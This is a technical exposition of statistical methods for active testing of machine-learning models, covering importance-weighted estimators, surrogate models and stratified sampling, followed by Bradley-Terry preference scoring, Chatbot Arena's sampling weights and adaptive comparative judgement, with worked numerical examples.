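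When labels are random, sampling in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss, the rule of Imberg and colleagues, gives a lower expected variance than sampling in proportion to the expected loss. Kossen and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call the latter the best that anyone can hope for. The difference is largest when the tester wants an error rate. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error on half of a large pool and a 25% chance on the other half. The expected variance of a single weighted draw is about 0.113 whether the tester samples uniformly or in proportion to the chance of error. In the second case, the rare mistakes on the reliable items get a weight of 13, which cancels the gain. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the chance of error lowers the variance to 0.073. Kossen and colleagues did save labels when estimating accuracy on real images,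 possibly in part because their minimum probability kept the weights down.

### How much the surrogate matters

In their largest experiments, Kossen and colleagues evaluated image classifiers trained on 50,000 images, with an ensemble of similar networks as the surrogate. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on FashionMNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it needed about half as many as random sampling.

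Using the evaluated model as its own surrogate takes the least computation, but because the two make the same predictions, the surrogate predicts a low loss for the model's confident mistakes. For an ordinary network trained on 250 FashionMNIST images, this choice did worse than random sampling. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Kossen and colleagues conclude that a surrogate need not be more accurate than the evaluated model if it makes different mistakes. In another test, an ensemble of five small networks was a better surrogate than a single larger one.

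Most of these results are median squared errors over many runs, and a median can hide the rare, large errors that importance weights produce. With two labels from the pool of ten and each hard item given a probability of 0.01, the median error is similar for LURE (0.18) and uniform sampling (0.16), but the root mean squared error is about four times as large for LURE (0.85 versus 0.21).

### Filling in the missing losses

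A surrogate that predicts every loss in the pool could also supply the estimate directly. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, do this by averaging the predicted losses:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{ASE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_n)}\left[\mathcal{L}(y, f(x_n))\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the surrogate after training on the labels collected so far. The labels enter the estimate only through this training. There are no weights, so the learner can always take the top-scoring item, and a better surrogate improves the predictions for the whole pool. In LURE, by contrast, an early label keeps the weight it got from an early and possibly poor proposal.

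The drawback is that errors in the surrogate go straight into the estimate, so the method converges only if the surrogate does. If a surrogate predicts a loss of 0.2 for each easy item in the pool of ten and 0.7 for each hard one, the estimate is 0.30 instead of 0.26, and it stays there unless retraining improves the surrogate. Kossen and colleagues split the error of their estimator into parts due to the finite pool, the limits of the surrogate's model class and its imperfect training. In their experiment with digits, the first two parts made up less than 0.04% of the error after one label.

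That experiment evaluated a network trained on 2,000 digits without any sevens, on a pool of 60,000 that included them. Kossen and colleagues chose items with a score called XWED, which is high where more data would change the surrogate's predictions and where the evaluated model's loss is likely to matter. The selected items were mostly sevens at first, then other digits once the surrogate could predict the loss on sevens. Over 100 runs, the surrogate estimator had a lower mean squared error than LURE, whose error jumped in some runs when an ambiguous or mislabelled digit was sampled. LURE did worse than random sampling when it used XWED or BALD to select items, so a rule that works well for improving a surrogate can still be a poor proposal for a weighted estimate.

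In tests on three sets of ordinary images, the surrogate was trained on 40,000 images and then kept fixed. The surrogate estimator used no test labels, but it was much more accurate than LURE with up to 50 labels. This works if the test images resemble the training images, but without labels the tester may not know whether they do. When images of the digit seven were missing from the training data and the surrogate was not updated, both methods did badly.

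### Testing large language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much computation for a large language model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a fixed language model as the surrogate, with a few labelled examples, usually 50, in its prompt. The surrogate can be smaller than the evaluated model. Its uncertainty alone can also determine which items to label, so the evaluated model has to process only those items.

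They evaluated versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text classification tasks. Across tasks, models and budgets of up to 400 labels, active testing had a median squared error 32% lower than random sampling. Since the squared error of a random sample falls roughly in proportion to the number of labels, active testing needs about a third fewer labels for the same error. The reduction varied widely, as the following table shows. The table includes results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and all the evaluated models in it have 70 billion parameters.

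| Task | Examples in the evaluated model's prompt | Surrogate | Squared error with 100 random labels ($\times 10^{-4}$) | Squared error with active testing ($\times 10^{-4}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | No | Llama 2 70B | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Financial news | Yes | Llama 2 70B | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Film reviews | Yes | Llama 2 70B | 16.9 | 30.1 |
| Film reviews | Yes | Llama 2 7B | 16.9 | 14.8 |
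| MMLU | Yes | Llama 2 7B | 41.9 | 51.3 |
| MMLU | Yes | Gemma 3 4B | 41.9 | 34.8 |

The failure on film reviews came from wrong labels. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 reviews on which the evaluated model had the highest losses and found that 75% were mislabelled. A good surrogate predicts a low loss for such a review, because both models assign high probability to the correct answer. The review is therefore rarely sampled, but when it is, its wrong label produces a large loss, which the weight multiplies. The weaker surrogate did better here. Removing 136 high-loss reviews solved the problem, but a tester cannot identify those reviews before obtaining the labels.

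On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter surrogate answered only 42% of the questions correctly. In Berrada and colleagues' results with 400 labels and the same evaluated model as in the table, the squared error of active testing was 30% higher than that of random sampling with the smaller Llama surrogate and 40% higher with the larger one. They nonetheless describe active testing as degrading gracefully in such cases, to about the level of random sampling.

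### Stratified sampling

In all of these tasks, the model chooses from a few fixed answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) evaluated models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They adapted LURE to this setting with two measures of uncertainty, but neither version beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They used stratified sampling, a standard survey method, instead.

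A stratified sampler divides the pool into groups, called strata, before buying any labels. It then draws a set number of items at random from each stratum and weights each stratum's average loss by its share of the pool:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{strat}} = \sum_{h}\frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar{\mathcal{L}}_h .$$

Here $N_h$ is the size of stratum $h$ and $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_h$ is the average loss on the items drawn from it. The estimate is unbiased for any division into strata, as long as every stratum gets at least one label. If the strata in the pool of ten are the eight easy items and the two hard ones, one label from each gives $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$ every time. Stratification removes the variance due to how many items from each stratum the sample contains, and leaves only the variance within the strata.

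Neyman allocation divides the labels so that this remaining variance is as small as possible. It gives stratum $h$ a number of labels proportional to $N_h\sigma_h$, where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the losses in that stratum. A tester does not know $\sigma_h$ in advance, so Liu and colleagues approximate it. They ask a smaller model each question ten times and sort the questions into five strata by how much its answers vary in meaning. In each stratum they compute $p_h$, the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, and replace $\sigma_h$ with

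$$\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75 .$$

For example, suppose a model gets 2% of the answers wrong in a stratum that contains 80% of a large pool, and 40% wrong in the rest. Suppose also that $p_h$ equals the model's accuracy in each stratum.

| Allocation of labels | Share that goes to the hard stratum | Variance relative to random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling without strata | 20% on average | 100% |
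| In proportion to stratum size | 20% | 73% |
| The rule of Liu and colleagues | 26% | 62% |
| Neyman allocation | 47% | 51% |

The square root is never more than 0.5, so adding 0.75 ensures that the sampler never draws from one stratum at more than 1.67 times the rate of another, apart from rounding. This gives up part of the possible gain but keeps the weights nearly equal if the smaller model is a poor guide.

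In the experiments, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same squared error, and 22.9% fewer on average. On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned version of MMLU, it needed 144 labels where random sampling needed 200. On a set of graduate-level science questions, with GPT-5.4 as the evaluated model and its smaller Nano version as the surrogate, it needed 22 labels where random sampling needed 30.

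The details of these comparisons are noisy. In one test with 100 labels, the approximate rule had 80.7% of the error of random sampling, while Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations had 85.7%. For given strata, no other allocation should have lower error than the latter except through rounding, so most of the gap must be due to chance. Many of the differences between versions of the method are smaller than that gap.

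LURE's failure probably has more to do with the range of its weights than with importance weighting itself, which Liu and colleagues blame. Their stratified estimate also weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, but its weights stay within a narrow range. A LURE proposal with a large uniform component could keep its weights in a narrow range too.

### Using predictions without inheriting their errors

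The surrogate estimator uses predictions for the whole pool but is biased, while LURE is unbiased but uses predictions only to select items. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine the two in prediction-powered active testing, described earlier, which applies LURE's weights $v_m$ to losses adjusted with a cheap predictor's proxy losses $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_n$ and their pool average $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$:

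$$\hat{R}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\left[\mathcal{L}_{i_m} - \lambda\left(\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{i_m} - \bar{\mathcal{L}}\right)\right] = \tilde{R}_{\text{LURE}} - \lambda C .$$

$C$ is LURE's estimate of the average of $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_n - \bar{\mathcal{L}}$ over the pool. That average is exactly zero, so any nonzero $C$ is sampling error that the tester can see. If the sample contains too many items with high proxy losses, $C$ is positive, and the formula lowers the estimate to compensate.

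The next table applies the idea to the pool of ten, using the predictor that gives easy items a loss of 0.2 and hard ones 0.7, and another that swaps the two values.

| Proxy losses (easy, hard) | $\lambda$ | Adjusted loss of an easy item | Adjusted loss of a hard item | Pool average | Standard deviation of one uniform draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 0.2, 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
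| 0.2, 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

The average is right in every row, but the scatter depends on the predictor and on $\lambda$. For a given proposal, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\tilde{R}_{\text{LURE}}] - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}[\tilde{R}_{\text{LURE}}, C] + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}[C],$$

which is lowest at $\lambda^* = \mathrm{Cov}[\tilde{R}_{\text{LURE}}, C]/\mathrm{Var}[C]$. At that value a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of LURE's variance remains, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $\tilde{R}_{\text{LURE}}$ and $C$. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%. If the two vary by similar amounts, $\lambda = 1$ reduces the variance when $\rho$ is above one half, and $\lambda = 0.5$ when it is above one quarter.

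$\lambda^*$ depends on how the estimate varies across runs, so one run is not enough to determine it. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues instead estimate the $\lambda$ that minimizes the average squared adjusted loss in the pool (1.6 in the example). They start with $\lambda = 0.5$ and update it after every 100 labels.

The small bias from fitting $\lambda$ to the same labels, mentioned earlier, has a simple form. Because $C$ averages zero, the estimate with a fitted $\hat{\lambda}$ has expectation

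$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde{R}_{\text{LURE}} - \hat{\lambda}C\right] = \hat{R} - \mathrm{Cov}[\hat{\lambda}, C].$$

Fitting $\lambda$ to the data can bias the estimate because $\hat{\lambda}$, unlike a fixed $\lambda$, can be too high in the same runs in which $C$ is too high. When the weights don't get too large, the random errors in $\hat{\lambda}$ and $C$ both shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt{M}$, so the bias shrinks like $1/M$ and soon becomes small compared with the remaining scatter. A tester could avoid the bias by computing each term $a_m$ of the estimate with a $\lambda$ based only on earlier labels, since the argument for PURE holds after any sequence of earlier draws.

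### What the predictions add in practice

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also changed the proposal to follow the expected size of the adjusted losses. They ran 1,000 trials with 500 labels each on four regression datasets and several image datasets. The table gives the median squared error on two of them, CIFAR-10 and Keggdirected, which describes metabolic networks.

| Method | Keggdirected ($\times 10^{-6}$) | CIFAR-10 ($\times 10^{-4}$) |
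|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 410 | 13 |
| LURE | 14 | 25 |
| Surrogate estimator | 32,000 | 26 |
| Active statistical inference | 45 | 0.98 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 11 | 1.0 |
| Prediction-powered, fitted $\lambda$ | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The number of labels saved was not reported, but by a rough conversion, random sampling would need about 4,000 of the pool's 10,000 labels, instead of 500, to match the result on CIFAR-10 with $\lambda = 0.5$. Part of this gain comes from the predictor rather than from the choice of which items to label. Random sampling with the same adjustment beat both plain random sampling and LURE, though selecting items actively lowered the error further.

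LURE's result on CIFAR-10 contrasts with that of Kossen and colleagues, who had found a fourfold saving on the same images. The two studies evaluated different models and used different surrogates, and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suspect that their own surrogate tracked the losses poorly. The size of the saving therefore depends on both the surrogate and the model, and a tester cannot infer it from published results on the same dataset.

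Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès proposed active statistical inference, the fourth method in the table, in 2024. It also combines a predictor with selected labels, but it can estimate any quantity that minimises an average loss, such as a regression coefficient. Like IWAL, its sequential version decides whether to label each item as it arrives, instead of choosing from the whole remaining pool. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' method clearly outperformed that version on Keggdirected. On CIFAR-10, where they used the version that sets all the probabilities in one batch, the two methods performed about equally well.

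According to Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) prove guarantees that hold at any sample size for the sequential version, and a 2025 method called Active Measurement uses LURE to estimate scientific totals, such as the number of birds in a set of images.

### Confidence intervals from chosen labels

A tester needs some idea of an estimate's error but normally has only one run from which to judge it. Berrada and colleagues estimate the mean squared error with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the weighted losses already collected and measures how much their average varies. They also put an approximate 95% interval around this error estimate. They report in their introduction that such intervals contained the true value 88% of the time, but in their results section they give about 94% for most runs with at least 100 labels. The method has no proof because it treats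 the weighted losses as independent, which they are not in active testing.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues derive an interval for the average loss itself. It uses the terms $a_m$ and the constants $c_m$ from LURE, with adjusted losses in place of the plain ones:

$$\hat{R}(\lambda) \pm z\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{M}}, \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m^2\left(a_m - \hat{R}(\lambda)\right)^2 .$$

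Here $z$ is 1.64 for a 90% interval and 1.96 for a 95% one. Each $a_m$ is an unbiased estimate, so their scatter shows how uncertain the average is. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives an interval for LURE. The proof requires a lower bound on the selection probabilities, losses without extreme outliers, and a variance that stabilizes as the labels accumulate. The proof also works with a fitted $\lambda$.

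The guarantee applies only to large samples. After 500 labels on CIFAR-10, the 90% intervals contained the true average in 89% to 90% of trials for the prediction-powered estimates, but in only 68% for LURE and 83% for random sampling. Active statistical inference reached 98%, which suggests its intervals were wider than necessary.

The interval is unreliable at small budgets because it depends on which losses the sample happens to contain. Suppose we apply the earlier proposal, which picks a hard item in only 2% of draws, to a large pool with the same mix of items. Many short runs will miss the hard items. In those runs, all the terms $a_m$ are nearly equal, so the interval is extremely narrow around an estimate far below the true average. A large uniform share in the proposal makes this less likely, and the interval is more trustworthy once the sample includes several items that the surrogate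 misjudged.

The interval also covers only the average loss over the pool, so it leaves out the variance from drawing the pool itself.

### One set of labels for several models

Testers often want to compare models using one set of labels. As with an IWAL sample, labels chosen for one model give an unbiased estimate for any other fixed model, but the variance can be much larger. Suppose a second model also has an average loss of 0.26 on the pool of ten, but its two hard items are among those that are easy for the first model. The table gives the standard deviation of one weighted draw.

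| Proposal | First model's loss | Second model's loss | Difference between the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Chosen for the first model (its hard items at 0.4 each) | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Equal mixture of the proposals for each model | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

When labels are chosen for the first model, evaluating the second takes about six times as many draws as uniform sampling would need for the same accuracy. A small sample will also usually miss the second model's mistakes, making that model look better than it is. The comparison between the two models is therefore worse than with uniform sampling, even though the estimate for the first is excellent.

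The mixture is better than uniform sampling in all three columns. If only the comparison matters, the best proposal is proportional to the size of the difference between the two losses, so it never selects items where both models do equally well or badly. IWAL's loss weighting uses the same idea. Neither Kossen and colleagues nor Berrada and colleagues tested how well labels chosen for one language model or image classifier work for another, so the size of the problem on real models is unknown. It should be smaller than in the example for models that make similar mistakes.

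The mixture cannot include a component for a model that does not exist yet, so if a test set will be used to evaluate future models, only the uniform component protects against very large weights.

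## What does the bias do to scores fitted to pairwise comparisons?

So far, each label has described a single item. Developers of language models often collect labels that compare two items. They show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, which most people find easier than marking each response consistently. The developers then use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts which response people prefer. Comparisons cost money, so developers may want to choose the pairs actively.

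The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y) - r(x,y'), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The predictions depend only on these differences, so adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows.

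Let $h$ be 1 if the person prefers $y$ and 0 if they prefer $y'$. The loss on one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -h\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-h)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

This is the ordinary logistic loss, with a pair of responses as the input and the preference as the label. If scores are linear in some features, the fit is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) sets up active selection this way. The learner therefore selects pairs. Four responses to one prompt give it six pairs to choose from, and LURE applies as before if $q_m(n)$ is the probability of drawing pair $n$. But selecting pairs also determines which other responses each response is compared with, and this can change the scores.

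### The average loss and the fitted scores

Suppose people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with true probability $\omega$. The expected loss on that pair is

$$-\omega\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\omega)\log\sigma(-\Delta) = H(\omega) + d_{\text{KL}}\left(\omega\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta)\right).$$

The entropy $H(\omega)$ is the loss that remains when the predicted probability is right, and it is highest when people are evenly split. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted preference.

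Both terms differ from pair to pair, so non-uniform selection biases the average loss even when the scores are perfect. Suppose people prefer response A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70%, and A to C 84.5%. Scores spaced 0.85 apart reproduce all three figures. The expected loss is 0.61 on each of the first two pairs and 0.43 on the third. The average is 0.55 if the pairs are equally common, but 0.47 if 80% of the comparisons are between A and C.

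The fitted scores approach the same values under either mix of pairs, because the true scores make the divergence zero on every pair. This holds only if selection does not depend on the hidden label, as with other well-specified models, and the comparisons connect all the responses.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves in general that, up to constants, the expected Bradley-Terry loss is the average divergence between actual and predicted preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If no set of scores makes every divergence zero, improving the fit on one pair makes it worse on another, and the common pairs have more influence on the scores. So the fitted scores are biased in the limit only if the model is misspecified. Much of the theory of active preference learning assumes a correct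 model. For example, Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour pairs that are nearly tied and fit an unweighted likelihood, which is consistent under that assumption.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on simulated preferences among 16 items, with up to 131,072 comparisons. One set of preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model. The second did not, but was built to have the same best-fitting scores as the first. The fitted scores approached their predicted target in both cases. The error in the predicted preferences fell to 2.8 percentage points for the first set but was still 6.6 points for the second. The experiment supports the theorem, but it did not vary the mix of pairs for the second set, so it did not test the consequence most relevant here, that a different mix leads to different scores.

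The mix of comparisons also matters when the model is right, because it affects how fast the scores converge. Pukdee and colleagues derive an error bound that is inversely proportional to a quantity they call connectivity, which is low when few comparisons would reveal some of the differences between responses. When each response has its own score, connectivity is a standard measure of how well linked a network is. For three responses with 80% of the comparisons on one pair, connectivity is 30% of its value under an equal mix.

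### Why one score per response may not be enough

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people do have such preferences when different attributes decide different comparisons. Someone might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity, and C over A for brevity.

*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) points out that averaging over annotators who disagree can also produce circles, even when each annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the last 30% rank them C, A, B. Then 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

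Mixing groups of annotators causes misspecification even when their combined preferences don't form a cycle. If half the annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model in which A scores 2 above B and B scores 2 above C, and the other half choose at random, the combined preferences are 69% for A over B and for B over C, and 74% for A over C. Scores that match the first two figures predict 83% for the third. More pairwise comparisons would not reveal the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mixture of annotator types, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three responses.

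How developers produce the pairs can also matter. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are generated independently. They warn that the model may be wrong if the pairs strongly violate this condition, such as when developers make the better response by editing the worse one.

A larger reward model does not solve these problems. It can make the score a more complicated function of the text, but each response still gets only one score. (A reward model that is too simple adds misspecification of the ordinary kind.)

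### Three responses, two rankings

The three groups of annotators show how the mix of pairs can reverse a ranking. At the best-fitting scores, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which follows from setting the derivative of the loss to zero. If all pairs are equally common, A wins 55% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 45%. By symmetry, A is as far above B as B is above C. Calling this gap $d$, the condition for A is

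$$\sigma(d) + \sigma(2d) = 0.7 + 0.4,$$

which gives $d \approx 0.134$. The fit ranks the responses A, B, C, with A about 0.27 above C.

Now suppose 80% of the comparisons are between C and A, with 10% for each of the other pairs. A rule that favours pairs with nearly even votes could produce such a mix, because C against A is the closest contest of the three. A now wins only 43% of its comparisons and C wins 57%. The condition becomes

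$$0.1\,\sigma(d) + 0.8\,\sigma(2d) = 0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.4,$$

so $d \approx -0.142$. The order reverses, and C is about 0.28 above A. No annotator has changed their mind, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions only makes the reversed order look more certain. The next table shows other mixes, with the remaining comparisons split equally between the other two pairs.

| Share of comparisons between C and A | A's score minus C's | Order |
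|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | A, B, C |
| One third | 0.27 | A, B, C |
| One half | 0 | All equal |
| 80% | −0.28 | C, B, A |
| Nearly all | −0.41 | C, B, A |

Importance weights restore the first fit. The weight on a pair is its target share divided by its actual share, so each comparison between C and A gets $\tfrac{1}{3}/0.8 \approx 0.42$ and each of the others gets $\tfrac{1}{3}/0.1 \approx 3.33$. Each pair then contributes a third of the total weight, and A's score is again 0.27 above C's.

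As usual, the weights increase the variance of the estimates. With the weighted 80% mix, the learner needs about 620 comparisons before the gap between A and C is twice its standard error, compared with about 470 if it samples the pairs equally. To place B relative to the midpoint of A and C with a given accuracy, it needs 3.3 times as many comparisons as it would with equal sampling.

Weighting also leaves the model misspecified. The restored scores predict that people prefer A to C 57% of the time, but people actually prefer C 60% of the time. On an equal mix of pairs, the restored scores have an average loss of 0.689. The reversed scores have an average loss of 0.708, which is worse than the 0.693 from predicting an even chance for every pair.

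### Which pairs should the scores describe?

The weights in the example depend on a decision to count all three pairs equally. A misspecified model has no "true" scores independent of such a decision, so anyone who weights comparisons has to state the target distribution of pairs.

The most direct choice of target is the pool of pairs from which the learner selected. Weighting to this target removes only the effect of active selection, and the weights are exact if the learner recorded its selection probabilities. However, a pool often reflects what was convenient to generate. A prompt with eight responses produces 28 pairs and a prompt with two produces one, so counting all pairs equally gives the first prompt 28 times the influence of the second. A developer who wants each prompt to count equally has to define the target that way.

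Another choice is the pairs that the reward model will meet in use. If an application generates several responses and shows the user the one with the highest score, what matters is how the model ranks responses from that application to its users' prompts. The weight is then a product:

$$\frac{\text{target share}}{\text{actual share}} = \frac{\text{target share}}{\text{pool share}}\times\frac{\text{pool share}}{\text{actual share}}.$$

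The second factor corrects for active selection, and the first corrects for a difference between the pool and the intended use. The developer usually has to estimate the first factor, and it can't make up for kinds of pair that the pool lacks. In a test by Pukdee and colleagues, reward models trained on two safety-focused datasets were 74% and 75% accurate on general instructions, while one trained on the same number of pairs from general instructions was 82% accurate.

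If developers use the reward model to train a language model, the relevant pairs come from the policy, the model being trained. This target fits the purpose best but changes during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a reward model reflects whatever the annotators respond to on the sampled distribution, and that optimising the policy can change the distribution of later comparisons. The weights can also grow quickly because each pair contains two responses. If the policy is five times as likely as the pool to produce each response, the pair's weight is 25.

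With circular preferences, the target may never stop changing. Suppose a policy gives one of the three responses 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If developers compare two independent responses from this policy and discard identical pairs, the most common response appears in 94% of the remaining pairs. The next table shows the scores fitted to those pairs.

| Policy's favourite | Fitted order |
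|---|---|
| A | C, A, B |
| C | B, C, A |
| B | A, B, C |

A policy that always moves to the top-scoring response would go from A to C to B and back to A. This is an extreme case, since developers usually limit how far a policy moves and real preferences are probably less circular. But it shows that "the policy's own pairs" is not one distribution, and that a developer has to say which version of the policy the weights refer to. (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes work by Munos and colleagues that handles circular preferences differently, by treating alignment as a game between two players.)

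The original pool seems the best default target for undoing active selection, because the weights for it are known. The other targets require a further correction, which would be needed even if the learner had picked pairs at random. For a policy that has moved far from the pool, collecting new comparisons is likely to work better than using large weights.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Chatbot Arena*, written when the site had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. They fit one Bradley-Terry score per model, so the method selects pairs of models to compare, while the visitor supplies the prompt.

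The site concentrated votes on models of similar strength. Chiang and colleagues then developed a rule that selects a pair $a$ in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for its win rate:

$$P_t(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat{\Sigma}_{aa}}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat{\Sigma}_{aa}}{n_a+1}},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of votes on the pair so far and $\hat{\Sigma}_{aa}$ is an estimate of variance. If two pairs have the same variance estimate, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400.

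To fit the scores, they divide the loss on each vote by the probability of showing the visitor that pair, as IWAL does. Their stated target is a uniform distribution over pairs of models. They don't assume that the Bradley-Terry model is right. Their confidence intervals use "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In that case, the scores are the best fit to the uniform target.

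In a simulation, random sampling needed 54% more votes than the active rule to estimate the win rates to a given precision, but only 5% more (17,200 against 16,400) to estimate the scores, which the leaderboard reports. Chiang and colleagues generated these votes from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, so the simulation could not test whether the weights help when the model is wrong.

The site has since changed both its weights and its sampling. A July 2025 entry in the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) of LMArena, as the site was then called, describes an improved scheme that weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often that kind of contest appears. According to the entry, this increases the variance of the scores, which widens the intervals and produces more ties. LMArena has also published the ranking code, including the weighting. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* as of September 2025,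 the chance of selection was higher for models with higher scores and greater uncertainty. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models are typically sampled uniformly, with new or leading models sampled more often.

Weights can't represent pairs that are never compared. Even leaving aside small-sample errors, both policies therefore go too far in claiming that the scores remain unbiased however the sampling probabilities are set. Arena requires at least one publicly available model in every contest, so two unreleased models never face each other. A retired model also never faces one added later. The Bradley-Terry model infers the missing results from comparisons with shared opponents, and the inference can be wrong. In the three-response example, a fit without any comparisons between A and C predicts that people prefer A to C 84% of the time, although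 they prefer C.

The uniform target also depends on which models are on the list. Suppose the same circular preferences hold among three language models, A, B and C, and someone adds an exact copy of C. With all pairs equally common, B now wins 57% of its contests, A 50% and each copy of C 47%. B overtakes A, although the preferences have not changed and the weights are correct.

Weights on pairs of models also don't correct for who votes or what they ask. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts may not resemble professional use. Still, weighting pairs is better than ignoring how they were sampled. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), an outside analysis, applies inverse-probability weights to Arena's win counts so that common pairs don't dominate.

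Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, two sampling policies can produce leaderboards that rank the same language models differently, even with unlimited votes. Their method uses the same target and kind of weights as Chiang and colleagues.

Sargent and colleagues reduce the added variance with a language model that guesses the preference on every pair for a large set of prompts without votes. Weighted human votes then correct the guesses, much as in prediction-powered active testing. In large samples, the resulting variance is never higher than with human votes alone. They also prove that, unless the guesses are perfect, the site must keep some randomness in how it samples pairs. In their semi-synthetic tests, based on real prompts and responses, the method gave narrower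 intervals than human votes alone. Intervals on current leaderboards can still be very wide. In a snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29.

### Adaptive comparative judgement in schools

Some examiners also grade essays by pairwise comparison. In comparative judgement, they repeatedly decide which of two essays is better, and a Bradley-Terry-type model turns the decisions into a scale. The adaptive version uses earlier decisions to pair essays of similar quality. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, report repeated claims that it achieves very high reliability with far fewer comparisons.

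The reliability figure estimates how much of the variation in the fitted scores reflects real differences between essays:

$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared standard error of the scores}}{\text{variance of the scores}}.$$

This figure rises when the scores spread out but their stated errors do not increase. In simulations, Bramley and Wheadon found that adaptive pairing could raise it substantially, and it could exceed 0.8 even when the decisions were random and the essays did not differ.

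The bias may start with lucky early wins. An essay that wins its first comparisons by chance next meets other early winners. It wins about half of those comparisons whether or not it is really better than average, so the results do little to lower its score. With random pairing, it would also meet early losers, and failing to beat them more than half the time would show that its early wins were luck.

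This inflation has a different cause from the reversal in the three-response example. Random decisions fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with equal scores for all essays, so misspecification cannot explain the inflation. It comes from having few comparisons per essay, chosen using the same results that determine the scores. Weighting towards a target mix of pairs is not an obvious remedy, because uneven weights add variance when data are already scarce.

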